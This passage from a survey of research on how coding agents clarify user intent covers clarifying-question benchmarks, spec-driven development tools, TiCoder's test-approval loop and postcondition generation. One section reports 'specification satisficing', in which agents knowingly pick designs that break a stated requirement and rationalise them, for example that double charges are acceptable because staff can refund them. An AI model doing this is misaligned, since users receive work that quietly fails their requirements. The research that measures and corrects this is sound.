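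| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore recovered 62% of what Luna had lost to the incomplete request, and 52% of what GLM-5.3 Flash had lost. Part of this gain probably has little to do with the client's purpose, because the acceptance tests run each program in a fixed way, with inputs and outputs in an agreed format, and an agent that never asks may not learn the format. The instructions also told the agents to ask about such details. In HiL-Bench, agents had to notice the gaps themselves, which may be one reason asking helped them less.

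Having the complete requirements helped more than using a stronger model. Luna passed 75% of the tasks with them, at least as many as Astra passed after asking its own questions. Yet Luna's calls cost about 10 cents a task in the standard set-up, while Astra's cost more than five dollars.

The agents mostly stopped asking questions too soon. By the end of the conversations, excluding unusually long and short ones, the client had fully explained between 34% and 54% of the requirements missing from the first request. The agents worked out some of the others from the files.

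The models also did not always understand what they were told. Of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, they later described 3% to 6% wrongly and another 2% to 15% incompletely. Sometimes an agent understood a requirement and still failed to implement it. In one task, Luna correctly stated that badly formed historical data should produce an error, while a valid empty history should produce an empty result. But its program first converted whatever it received into a list. This turned one kind of bad input into a valid empty list, so that input produced no error.

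### Asking fewer and better questions

Asking more questions doesn't reliably lead to a better specification. *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn’t Code* (2026) describes SpecBench, which gives an agent a broad request and the user's earlier conversations, and lets it ask a limited number of questions. The agent must predict how the user would make a set of design choices, and then write a specification. Claude Code and Cursor usually used up their questions without producing better specifications. Gemini CLI stopped early even when told to continue until it was confident, and its predictions sometimes got worse as the conversation went on.

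Buddy, an assistant built alongside SpecBench, roughly follows the value-of-information rule. It lists the main design choices and the alternatives for each. Simulated users, based on the real user's past conversations, then predict which alternative the user would pick. Buddy asks the user only about choices that the predictions leave uncertain. It asked far fewer questions than the other agents and wrote the highest-rated specifications. The method depends on how well past conversations predict the present case, because Buddy won't ask about a choice if its simulated users agree on the wrong answer.

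In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help an agent fix bugs. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports and measured how often the agent still succeeded. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, seemed to matter most, although the estimates for each kind of information overlapped. They also compared questions answerable from the original report with questions that were not. Users can share an error message or a version number, but few can describe the internal order in which a program's components run.

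The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions before another model attempted the repair. Its reward had four equal parts, for not asking about what the report already said, for not reusing stock questions, for asking things the user could answer, and for asking about the kinds of information that had mattered most. On 250 incomplete reports, the results were:

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
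|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three reports in the number of bugs fixed, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. For a report about stray spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked for a minimal project and asked whether the spaces were explicit characters or came from the typesetting system. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions.

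When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. The evidence for this is thin, because the agent still did slightly better than with no questions, and the measured share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain the whole drop. The measure of answerability is also rough, since a real user could look up a version number that the original report never mentioned.

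### When answers make the result worse

In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) found that asking questions can lower a model's success rate even when the answers are good. They used 189 tasks in which a model turns a description of a function into a formal specification in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions and rewrote the description to include the answers. A second copy of the same model played the developer. It could see the reference solution and the tests, but had to answer each question in at most three sentences of ordinary language. Four models then wrote Lean specifications from the new descriptions, and the table gives the percentage that were correct.

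| Model writing the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 60.3 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. GPT-5.6 with up to three questions had the clearest gain, with 24 tasks going from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. For Sonnet 4.6, 24 tasks improved and 29 got worse. Each task had only one attempt in each condition, so some of these changes are due to chance.

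The largest losses were in the postconditions. After up to three questions, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer specifications that Lean accepted, 147 instead of 162, but a slightly larger share of those were correct. The answers may have given the model better information but also more to translate, and so more chances to make a mistake. The formula for V(a) leaves out this effect because it assumes the agent makes the best possible use of each answer. Allaham and colleagues held a new conversation for each of the four models, so the table can't show which model makes the best use of the same answers.

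### Asking early or late

When Li and colleagues let Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash alternate between asking and coding, instead of finishing their questions first, Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also understood the client's wishes less well by the end. The researchers suspect that the agents confused assumptions they had already dropped with the current requirements. These two scored lowest of the nine models on understanding, so stronger ones may cope better. In the original Upwork conversations, clients gave on average 69% of the requirements missing from their first request in the first quarter of the exchange.

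HiL-Bench shows that an agent can miss most of the gaps in a task if it asks its questions too early. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. For example, an agent can't ask which of seven similar rating columns the user means until it has seen the columns.

The two results are compatible, because an agent can study the project, then ask questions, and only then write code. SWE-Clar's standard procedure allows this by letting agents inspect the files between questions. Asking before coding works less well for choices that appear only once some of the code exists. Developers seem to want agents to check in at those points too. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watch an agent's output and step in when necessary, mostly when it departs from the task's intent,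 scope or direction. They wanted agents to pause at much the same points.

Other benchmarks let the agent and a simulated user keep talking while the agent works. In SWE-Interact (2026), the simulated user reveals requirements gradually and comments on the code as it develops. In Ambig-SWE (2026), the agent can question a simulated version of the person who reported a bug.

### Simulated clients and real ones

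The clients in these benchmarks are unusually good at answering questions because they have the complete requirements in front of them, reply at once and don't get tired. TiGanEval is an exception, since its simulated user doesn't know all the requirements. In SWE-Clar, another AI model even checks each reply before the agent sees it, whereas a real client who misremembers a rule has nobody to correct the answer. That model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision, about 300 of which were wrong.

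Two studies compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that handle tasks such as retail customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong and behaved more alike. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that an agent's success rate could change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Neither study involved programming, but a client who volunteers less information and answers less consistently would probably make SWE-Clar harder as well.

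Training on simulated users can still produce questions that help real ones. M R and colleagues trained a model to ask about details missing from requests for pictures and tested it with 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, described it, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked before the assistant produced an image. With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The similarity between the final description and a reference description of the photograph also rose about twice as much. But the questions and answers were longer, so people read and wrote more words in total.

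The simulated impatient user stopped answering at random, with a rising chance of stopping as the conversation went on. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, a reason the simulation left out. This would explain why better questions led to shorter conversations. Participants could also look at the picture they wanted throughout, which made their task easier than commissioning software.

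The closest test with real programmers is *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, which studied a tool that asks yes-or-no design questions before an agent writes any code. In the study, 14 programmers each added one feature to a conference-management program with Aporia and another with Claude Code. One task was to decide who could see which details of a submitted paper. With Aporia, participants made about three times as many design decisions and did not report significantly more mental effort. Afterwards, they described from memory the rules their program enforced. Their descriptions contradicted the code on 4.7% of the rules with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. These percentages measure how well participants understood what they had built, not whether it was what they needed.

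The study also found problems that testing with a simulated client, whose answers are fixed, would miss. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and also asked the program to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the program had no data on either. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper but accepted it after learning that the code already had one, so the question changed the preference it was meant to discover. Three participants found it hard to change direction once they had started answering.

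## Written specifications that guide the agent

Once a chat session ends, a coworker can't review the answers the user gave in it and the next agent can't read them, as Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026). In *spec-driven development*, the user and the agent first agree on a written specification, and the agent then works from it.

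The idea of specifying software before building it is about fifty years old, but specifications took so long to write that most projects did without them. An agent can draft one in minutes and can read ordinary prose, so the specification doesn't have to be in a formal language that a computer can check. Agarwal and colleagues found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them added since the start of 2025.

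### From request to code

In Amazon's coding tool Kiro, the user types a request and Kiro drafts a requirements document, which the user corrects and confirms. Kiro then writes a design that covers the program's components, data and error handling. After the user reviews the design, Kiro divides the work into tasks, which the agent carries out one at a time or all together. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* advises users to get the requirements right before committing to a design.

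GitHub's Spec Kit follows much the same steps through commands that users type into their own coding agent. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) tells users to describe what they want and why in the first step, and to save technical direction for the plan. Each step produces a text file that the agent reads in the next one.

Kiro writes requirements in the fixed form "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". The earlier payment example was missing the requirement that the shop must not charge an order twice. The table shows how that requirement might look at each stage.

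| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Add a retry module to pay again. |
| Requirement | WHEN a payment times out THE SYSTEM SHALL try again without charging the order twice. |
| Design | Every attempt to pay for an order carries the same reference number. If the payment service has already charged that number, it returns the earlier result and takes no more money. |
| Task | Send the reference number with every attempt. Test a payment that succeeds but whose response is lost. |
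| Code | The retry function and its test. |
| Later change | The shop lets customers split an order between two cards. The requirement becomes one charge per card, and each card gets its own reference number. |

An owner who reads a draft requirement to charge the customer again after a timeout can object before any code exists. But the owner may not think of double charges if the draft doesn't mention them. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* describes a check for contradictions, constraints that can't all hold, and vague phrases such as "large files". Such a check works best on problems visible in the text.

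Users can also skip most of the reading. Kiro's *Feature Specs* describes a mode called Quick Spec, in which the user answers some questions and Kiro produces all three documents without stopping for approval. This saves time, but the user no longer confirms the requirements before Kiro bases a design on them.

The tools differ most in how they handle later changes. In Kiro, the user edits the requirements document and has Kiro update the design and tasks to match. OpenSpec, an open-source tool, keeps a library of specifications for the current system, with one file per capability, and a folder for each proposed change. Each proposed change must mark which requirements it adds, modifies or removes, and give a reason for each removal. When the work is finished, OpenSpec merges the changes into the library and archives the folder. Spec Kit starts a new folder for each change and lets the team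 decide whether to keep the old specifications up to date.

Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, calls a specification written for one task "spec-first" and one that the team keeps and updates "spec-anchored". In the most ambitious version, "spec-as-source", people edit only the specification, never the code. Böckeler tried this with the tool Tessl and got different code from the same specification on different runs. To make the results more repeatable, Böckeler had to make the specification more and more specific, which is consistent with Gonzalez's argument that a sufficiently detailed specification is code.

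### What developers write, read and keep

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. They also analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments and the specification files in 266 active repositories.

Most of the toolmakers wanted a specification to describe what the software should do and leave out how to build it. Most of the other users included both. The researchers used a language model to classify 1,000 documents from the repositories, and they estimate that 78% of the files contain implementation detail. Users added it where they expected the agent to do badly or where the agent lacked information, such as the error codes of an internal system. Three-quarters of the specifications with implementation detail name particular items such as functions, files and library versions. These details can go out of date when programmers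 reorganise the code, even if the program's behaviour stays the same, a drawback that none of the participants mentioned.

Agents drafted most of the specifications, and people supplied the intent and corrected the drafts. But most tool users read the specifications only in part or gave them to another agent to review. Those who read them in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three.

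Some participants kept their specifications current, some wrote a new one for each change and kept the old ones as a record, and a few threw them away once the code was done. In the repositories, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded revision. Many of the files are records of finished changes, and moving a file to OpenSpec's archive disconnects it from its earlier revisions, so this figure doesn't show that developers neglect their specifications.

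The interviews are better evidence of problems, since most participants had seen code and specification diverge. Suppose the specification says that a login session expires after 30 minutes. If the agent implements 60 minutes, the researchers call it *implementation drift*. If the team later changes the limit to 60 and nobody updates the specification, they call it *spec decay*. An automatic check can find the mismatch in both cases, but somebody still has to decide which number is right.

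Most participants thought that specifications made agents more reliable, although they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit that compared working with and without specifications wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Its spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) and took about twice as long. Teamwork benefited most clearly in the few organisations where people outside software development also read the specifications. One product owner told a participant that they could now see what their developers were doing.

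Some participants also learned what they wanted by working on a specification. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this could explain much of the benefit, in which case any method that makes developers think before delegating should work about as well. They propose an experiment in which some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, others write one but don't share it with the agent, and the rest write none.

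### Do better specifications produce better software?

Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, such as whether requirements were unambiguous and whether anyone could check them. They drew 40 practices from the best examples. One is to mark undecided points so that the agent doesn't fill them in silently. Another is to give measurable limits, such as one project's requirement for results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices". A third is to write "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

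Each practice had support from most of the 15 practitioners interviewed, but some doubted that every practice was worth the effort. One expected current AI to work out numerical limits for itself. Another doubted that anyone would read long documents linking every requirement to its code.

In repositories in the top third for specification quality, 11.8% of commits (saved sets of changes) were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. The top group's code was also less complex, but the median number of bugs per thousand lines, as estimated by an automatic code checker, was almost the same in the two groups (0.235 and 0.248).

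These comparisons can't show that better specifications reduced the bug fixing. The top repositories had a median of 12.5 contributors and the bottom ones had three, so the top group may have been better-run projects. The bug-fix figure also depends on how developers label their work, because Claudino and colleagues counted commits whose messages began with words such as "fix". They present the associations as hypotheses to test in later studies.

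Controlled evidence is scarce. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes a small set of experiments with a banking program that had to obey 20 rules, such as never applying the same transfer twice. A weaker model had a pass rate of 23.8% when asked for the code directly, and the same rate when asked for a specification and the code in a single prompt. The rate rose to 45% when the model wrote a specification and then implemented it in a separate step. The sample was too small to rule out chance, and the second step gave the model more time to work. A strong model, which already did very well, gained only about two points.

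The same experiments suggest that the specification itself contributed little on easier tasks. Two strong models succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote code immediately, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they first reasoned about unusual cases without writing a specification.

In these experiments the model wrote its own specification, so the specification added no information about what the user wanted. Success rates rose far more in TiGanEval and SWE-Clar when agents received the requirements missing from the request. This suggests that a specification helps mainly through what the user adds or corrects.

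InfoQ also tested whether a specification helps people check the result. Five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-written banking services, one with the specification and one with only a list of the service's functions. They found about 52% of the faults either way. With the specification, they took 48 minutes instead of 27, but they could tie 81% of their findings to a particular requirement. Without it, they often couldn't tell whether a behaviour was intended. Specifications may help reviewers less in banking than in other domains, because most programmers already know that a transfer shouldn't create money, whereas they wouldn't know a particular client's refund policy.

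### How much to write

The article from O'Reilly that puts the lowest total cost between no specification and a complete one gives no measurements, but its reasoning is easy to illustrate. Suppose a vague request would cause 60 minutes of rework. The user writes down the most important requirement first, then the next, and each takes five minutes to write and check. If each one halves the rework that remains, the total cost of writing *n* requirements is

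C(n) = 5n + 60/2ⁿ minutes

The total time for writing requirements and doing rework is 60 minutes with no requirements, 22.5 with three and about 50 with ten. A fourth requirement would save less than four minutes of rework, which is less than the time needed to write it. Likewise, a clarifying question is worth asking only if it saves more time than it takes.

How much detail a specification needs depends on the work. O'Reilly recommends more detail for predictable jobs, such as converting data from one format to another, where requirements are easy to state and test. Exploratory work needs less, mainly a statement of what must and must not happen. When several agents pass work to one another, each handover needs a precise description, because the second agent will treat the first one's misunderstanding as fact.

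Old specifications can also do harm, because an agent that reads last month's plan beside today's code may not be able to tell which to follow. O'Reilly therefore recommends that, once the code and tests exist, the team delete descriptions of what the code already makes plain and keep what code expresses badly, such as business reasons, safety constraints and things the program is meant not to do.

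Agents have made specifications much easier to write, but someone still has to read them. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit created so many repetitive files for a medium-sized feature that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code. The agent didn't reliably follow the files either. It mistook descriptions of existing classes for instructions to write new ones, and produced duplicates. Böckeler used the tools in September 2025, and Kiro has since added a separate process for bug fixes. But participants in Agarwal and colleagues' 2026 interviews still complained about long specifications written by agents.

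Böckeler's objection is strongest for programmers, who could read the code instead. The shop owner can't, but can make the decision about double charges when it is written as a sentence rather than code. Even for programmers, some parts of a specification deserve more attention than others. In Agarwal and colleagues' interviews, most of the participants who set or checked the acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. The researchers therefore recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents write the rest of the specification.

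### Whether agents can find faults in a specification

Giving a draft to a second agent for criticism would save people some of this reading. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find and repair the faults in a technical design, using 58 proposals for changes to large open-source projects, including Linux and Python. For each test, the agent received the original proposal, the code as it stood at the time and earlier proposals. The researchers compared its criticisms and suggested revisions with those of the experts who had reviewed the proposal.

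One proposal for Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across many computers, was meant to prevent a kind of deadlock. If two jobs each need four graphics processors at once, the cluster has only four, and Kubernetes gives two to each job, both wait forever. The proposed design still assigned processors one at a time and held them until the whole job had a place, so the same deadlock could occur. It also let each application decide how long to hold the processors, whereas in Kubernetes administrators control how applications share resources. An agent could have implemented this design exactly and produced a system that didn't solve the problem.

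The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the experts. All 23 agents missed 35.6% of the experts' points. They did worst on high-level design decisions, such as a proposal's scope and rationale, where their average score was 11.1%.

The scores may understate how useful the agents' reviews were. Agents got no credit for valid criticisms that the experts hadn't made, and the experts knew their projects well, having been involved in them for an average of 4.3 years. Still, a second agent seems least likely to notice when the specification describes the wrong thing to build, which is the kind of fault that matters most to a client.

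### When the agent settles for less

An agent may also understand a sound requirement and decide not to meet it. Wang and Zhang call this *specification satisficing*, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that seems good enough. Let D be the task description and r a requirement in it. The agent satisfices on r when

1. it considers a choice a⁺ that meets r, given D;
2. it commits to another choice it has considered, a°, that does not meet r, given D; and
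3. it accepts a° because, with premises of its own that don't follow from D, a° appears to meet r.

The first condition distinguishes satisficing from a simple oversight, because the agent has thought of a correct solution.

One example is the data-repair task described earlier, in which the agent first planned to apply new data only to the failed fields. The task comes from cattrs, a Python library. Under the first plan, a failed field would lose its original error message if the new data didn't cover it. To keep the message, which the task didn't require, the agent chose the design that could overwrite good fields. When Wang and Zhang's method, SatisFix, made the agent reconsider, the agent found a way to keep the error message without changing the good fields. The new code passed all 69 tests.

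Wang and Zhang identify four kinds of reason agents give for such choices. The table applies each to the rule against charging an order twice, and shows how often two models reported choices of that kind across the 113 DeepSWE tasks.

| Reason | What an agent might conclude about double charges | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | "Once" can mean once per attempt. | 36 | 77 |
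| Narrowed scope | A payment that timed out will never have gone through. | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | Double charges will be rare, and staff can refund them. | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | The owner also wants every timed-out payment retried, so this rule has to give way. | 13 | 23 |

Two AI agents classified the reports, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. The totals include cases where the model was still undecided.

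SatisFix raised Luna's average success rate from 44.3% to 50.2% and the cost per task from 64 to 90 cents. Most of the gain seems to come from asking the agent for advice. The first message claims to come from the people who wrote the task and says they may revise it, so the agent can report a doubtful choice as advice rather than as a mistake. A second message withdraws the claim and tells the agent that the task hasn't changed. When the researchers asked for the same information without presenting it as a request for advice, Luna solved 43.4% of the tasks, the same share as the unaided agent in a comparable run.

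The method has limits even when the specification is clear. It intervenes only once, before the agent writes code, so it can't catch choices the agent makes later. DeepSeek V4 Flash also did worse than usual on the 36 tasks where it reconsidered three or more such choices, solving 44% of them instead of 54%. Wang and Zhang suggest that by then the model's whole plan may have depended on those choices.

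SatisFix returns the reports to the agent, but a user could read them too. Luna's reports contained fewer than one such choice per task on average, so checking these choices would take much less time than reading a full design. A shop owner who saw "staff can refund them" in a report could reject the idea before any customer paid twice.

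## Tests and assertions that the user approves

A computer can't run a specification written in prose. If the shop's requirements say that a retry must not charge an order twice, a person or a model still has to judge whether the code meets this requirement. Lahiri wants AI tools to translate what the user means into statements that a computer can check, and describes a spectrum of such statements.

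| Form | Example | How a computer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | For `[1,2,3,2,4]`, the answer is `[1,3,4]`. | It runs the program on that input and compares the answers. |
| Runtime assertion | Every number in the answer occurs exactly once in the input. | It evaluates the statement on each answer as the program runs. |
| Logical contract | The same statement, for every possible list. | A program verifier tries to prove it before the program runs. |
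| Domain-specific language | A complete description of the layout of a network message, in a notation made for the purpose. | It generates the program from the description. |

Forms further down the table can rule out more mistakes, but they take more effort to write and check. Tests and runtime assertions work in any common programming language, while the other two need special tools. Whatever the form, someone who knows what the software should do has to approve the statement, because a computer will check the software against a wrong statement as strictly as against a right one.

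### How TiCoder chooses a question

Users seldom include tests in their requests, and they struggle to think of enough examples to rule out every misreading. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced TiCoder, a research system that writes the tests itself and asks the user to judge them.

1. The user describes a function in a sentence or two and gives its name and inputs.
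2. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests. In the experiments it wrote 100 programs and 50 tests for each problem.
3. TiCoder runs the programs on the test inputs. It also adds new tests, using the answers that the programs actually gave as the expected outputs. If any of the programs is right, some of these tests will be right too.
4. It picks the test on which the programs are most evenly divided, and shows the user the input and the output.
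5. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". "Undefined" is for inputs that the function isn't meant to handle, such as the square root of −4.
6. After a "yes", TiCoder discards every program that gives a different output. After a "no", it discards every program that gives the output shown. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
7. It repeats the last three steps until it reaches a limit on questions or runs out of tests. The user then receives the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass, and the approved tests.

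The approved tests stay with the code, so a coworker or another agent can run them again after a later change.

Suppose a user asks for "the shared elements of two lists", one of Lahiri's examples, and the model writes eight programs:

- Four keep repeats, so a number that occurs twice in both lists appears twice in the answer. They follow the order of the first list.
- Two return each shared number once, in the order of the first list.
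- One returns each shared number once, in ascending order.
- One misreads the request and returns every number found in either list, once each, in ascending order.

TiCoder gives each test the score

s = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

where p is the number of remaining programs that pass the test and f is the number that fail it. Programs that crash count towards neither. A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1, and a test that they all pass or all fail scores 0.

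| Test | Pass | Fail | Score | Left after "yes" | Left after "no" | Left on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]` give `[2,3]` | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 7 | 1 | 6.25 |
| `[3,1]` and `[1,3]` give `[1,3]` | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` give `[2,2]` | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last column assumes that the user is equally likely to want any of the eight programs. The chance of a "yes" is then p/8, and the average number of programs left is (p² + f²)/8, which is smallest when p and f are equal. The user will probably say "yes" to the test with the answer `[2,3]`, the one most people would think of first, and that removes only one program.

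TiCoder therefore starts with the test about `[2,2]`. The user wants each number once and answers "no", which leaves four programs. The test with `[3,1]` and `[1,3]` now splits these into two pairs. If the user says "yes" to ascending order, two programs are left, and the test with the answer `[2,3]` separates them. Three answers are enough to pick one program out of eight. No method could guarantee this with fewer yes-or-no answers, since each gives at most one bit of information.

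The question about order is awkward for a user who doesn't care about the order of the numbers, because "yes" and "no" both discard acceptable programs. "Undefined" does no harm, but it wastes a question.

The scoring rule can also waste questions by ignoring crashes. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the highest-scoring test gave the function an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, for a score of 8/11. But the function wasn't meant to handle empty lists, so the answer was "undefined" and all 80 programs remained candidates.

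If every program contains the same misreading, all the tests score 0, because the programs all give the same results. TiCoder may still show the user a test that reflects the misreading. If the user answers "no", TiCoder would discard every program, and the user would at least learn that something is wrong.

Lahiri and colleagues tried the rule on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with OpenAI's Codex model. A reference solution answered the questions in place of a user. Without any questions, 48% of Codex's programs were right. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was right when TiCoder chose its tests at random and when it chose those with the most even split.

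| Questions | Random test | Most even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 85.9% |

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so they have less to gain. In Fakhoury and colleagues' later experiments on the same problems, five TiCoder questions raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 70% to 83%. With another version of GPT-4, putting a correct test in the prompt raised the rate from 67% to 78%, while one TiCoder question raised it to 82% without anyone having to write a test. TiCoder discards any program that fails an approved test, whereas a model with a test in its prompt can still produce a program that fails it.

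### When people answer the questions

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. Each participant did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five. The correct program came from MBPP, and AI had written the four faulty ones. One assistant showed all five programs. Another first asked for a yes-or-no judgment on two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The last showed only the inputs of the tests and asked the participant to write the outputs.

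| Assistant | Correct judgments | Average time | Reported mental load (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| User writes the outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the reported load. The differences in time could be due to chance.

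Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to compare. The researchers had picked tests that each ruled out one or two of the five programs, so anyone who answered correctly had only three or four left. TiCoder won't always find such useful tests. The functions were also only a few lines long, and participants couldn't edit the code or the request. For a large program, TiCoder would have to generate many complete versions to find where they differ, which Lahiri lists as an open problem.

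Mistaken answers are a more serious risk, because a wrong "yes" or "no" always discards the right program. If each answer has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the right program has only a 77% chance of remaining after five questions. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the answer for `[1,2,4,6]` approved it. When the assistant instead asked participants to write the answer themselves, half wrote 3. The simulated user never makes this mistake, which is why writing the outputs beat yes-or-no answers in the simulations. The researchers point out that if the assistant had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too.

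The user may need to check only some of the tests. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests asking the user for feedback where the expected behaviour is ambiguous. According to the survey, research is still needed on whether this works as well as having the user approve every test.

### How models turn prose into assertions

An approved test specifies what the program should do with one input. A postcondition can state the general rule. It can also allow the items in the output to appear in any order, while a test with a single expected output requires a particular order.

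In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) gave language models the name and description of a function and asked for a postcondition in the function's programming language. The instructions had to be explicit, because otherwise the models tended to return single examples or code that did more than check the result.

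The researchers compared a prompt that asked for the function's whole behaviour with one that asked for a single aspect of it. One function had to replace each space in a text with an underscore, and any run of more than two spaces with a hyphen. When asked for the whole behaviour, GPT-4 included a clause that forbade two underscores in a row, which is what two spaces should produce. When asked for one aspect, it wrote that the result contains no spaces. This is true of the correct output, but a program that deleted every space would also satisfy it.

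Across 164 short Python problems, 63% of GPT-4's attempts at full postconditions were consistent with the correct program, compared with 77% of its attempts at simpler postconditions. But among the consistent postconditions, the full ones caught 85% of wrong programs on average, while the simpler ones caught only 52%.

Functions in real projects are harder to describe, because they often change something instead of just returning an answer. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) gives the example of a Java function that reads a quoted passage and should move a position marker past it. In the faulty version, the marker sometimes stayed where it was. An assertion that runs only after the function has finished can't detect this, because the old position is gone. The paper's tool, also called SpecProbe, prompts the model for any libraries the check needs, the values to record before and after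 the call, and the condition that must hold between them. It then wraps the function in code that records the marker's position, runs the function and raises an error if the marker hasn't advanced.

### Measuring an assertion

A postcondition is *sound* if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, measures both using only a set of tests. Let T be the tests, each with an input i and a right output o, and let φ(i, o) be true when the postcondition accepts o as an answer to i. The postcondition is sound on T if

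φ(i, o) is true for every (i, o) in T

To measure completeness, a program changes the outputs, for example by dropping a number from a list or adding one. Let T′ be the set of altered tests, each with an output o′ that differs from o. Then

completeness = (number of altered tests in T′ for which φ(i, o′) is false) / (number of altered tests in T′)

One of Lahiri's examples is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for the shared elements of two lists. It has two clauses: every number in the answer occurs in both lists, and no number occurs twice in the answer. For `[3,4,5,6]` and `[5,7,4,10]`, the right output is `[4,5]`, which both clauses allow, so the specification is sound on this test. Suppose the altered outputs are these five:

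| Altered output | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `[6]` | No | 6 is not in both lists |
| `[4,5,8]` | No | 8 is in neither list |
| `[4,5,5]` | No | 5 occurs twice |
| `[4]` | Yes | Nothing requires the 5 |
| `[5]` | Yes | Nothing requires the 4 |

The specification rejects three of the five, so its completeness is 0.6, which matches the score Lahiri reports. Human reviewers had rated it "strong", but even an empty list would satisfy both of its clauses. Adding a clause that requires the answer to include every number found in both lists fixes this.

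The tests can be wrong as well. Several specifications in Lahiri's study failed the soundness check because somebody had miscopied a test, in one case giving the cube of 5 as 25. An altered output can still be correct, as `[5,4]` is when order doesn't matter, and a specification shouldn't score lower for accepting it.

Endres and colleagues alter the program instead of the output. Given a set C of wrong programs, the completeness of a sound postcondition is

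completeness = (number of programs c in C for which φ(i, c(i)) is false on at least one test input i) / (number of programs in C)

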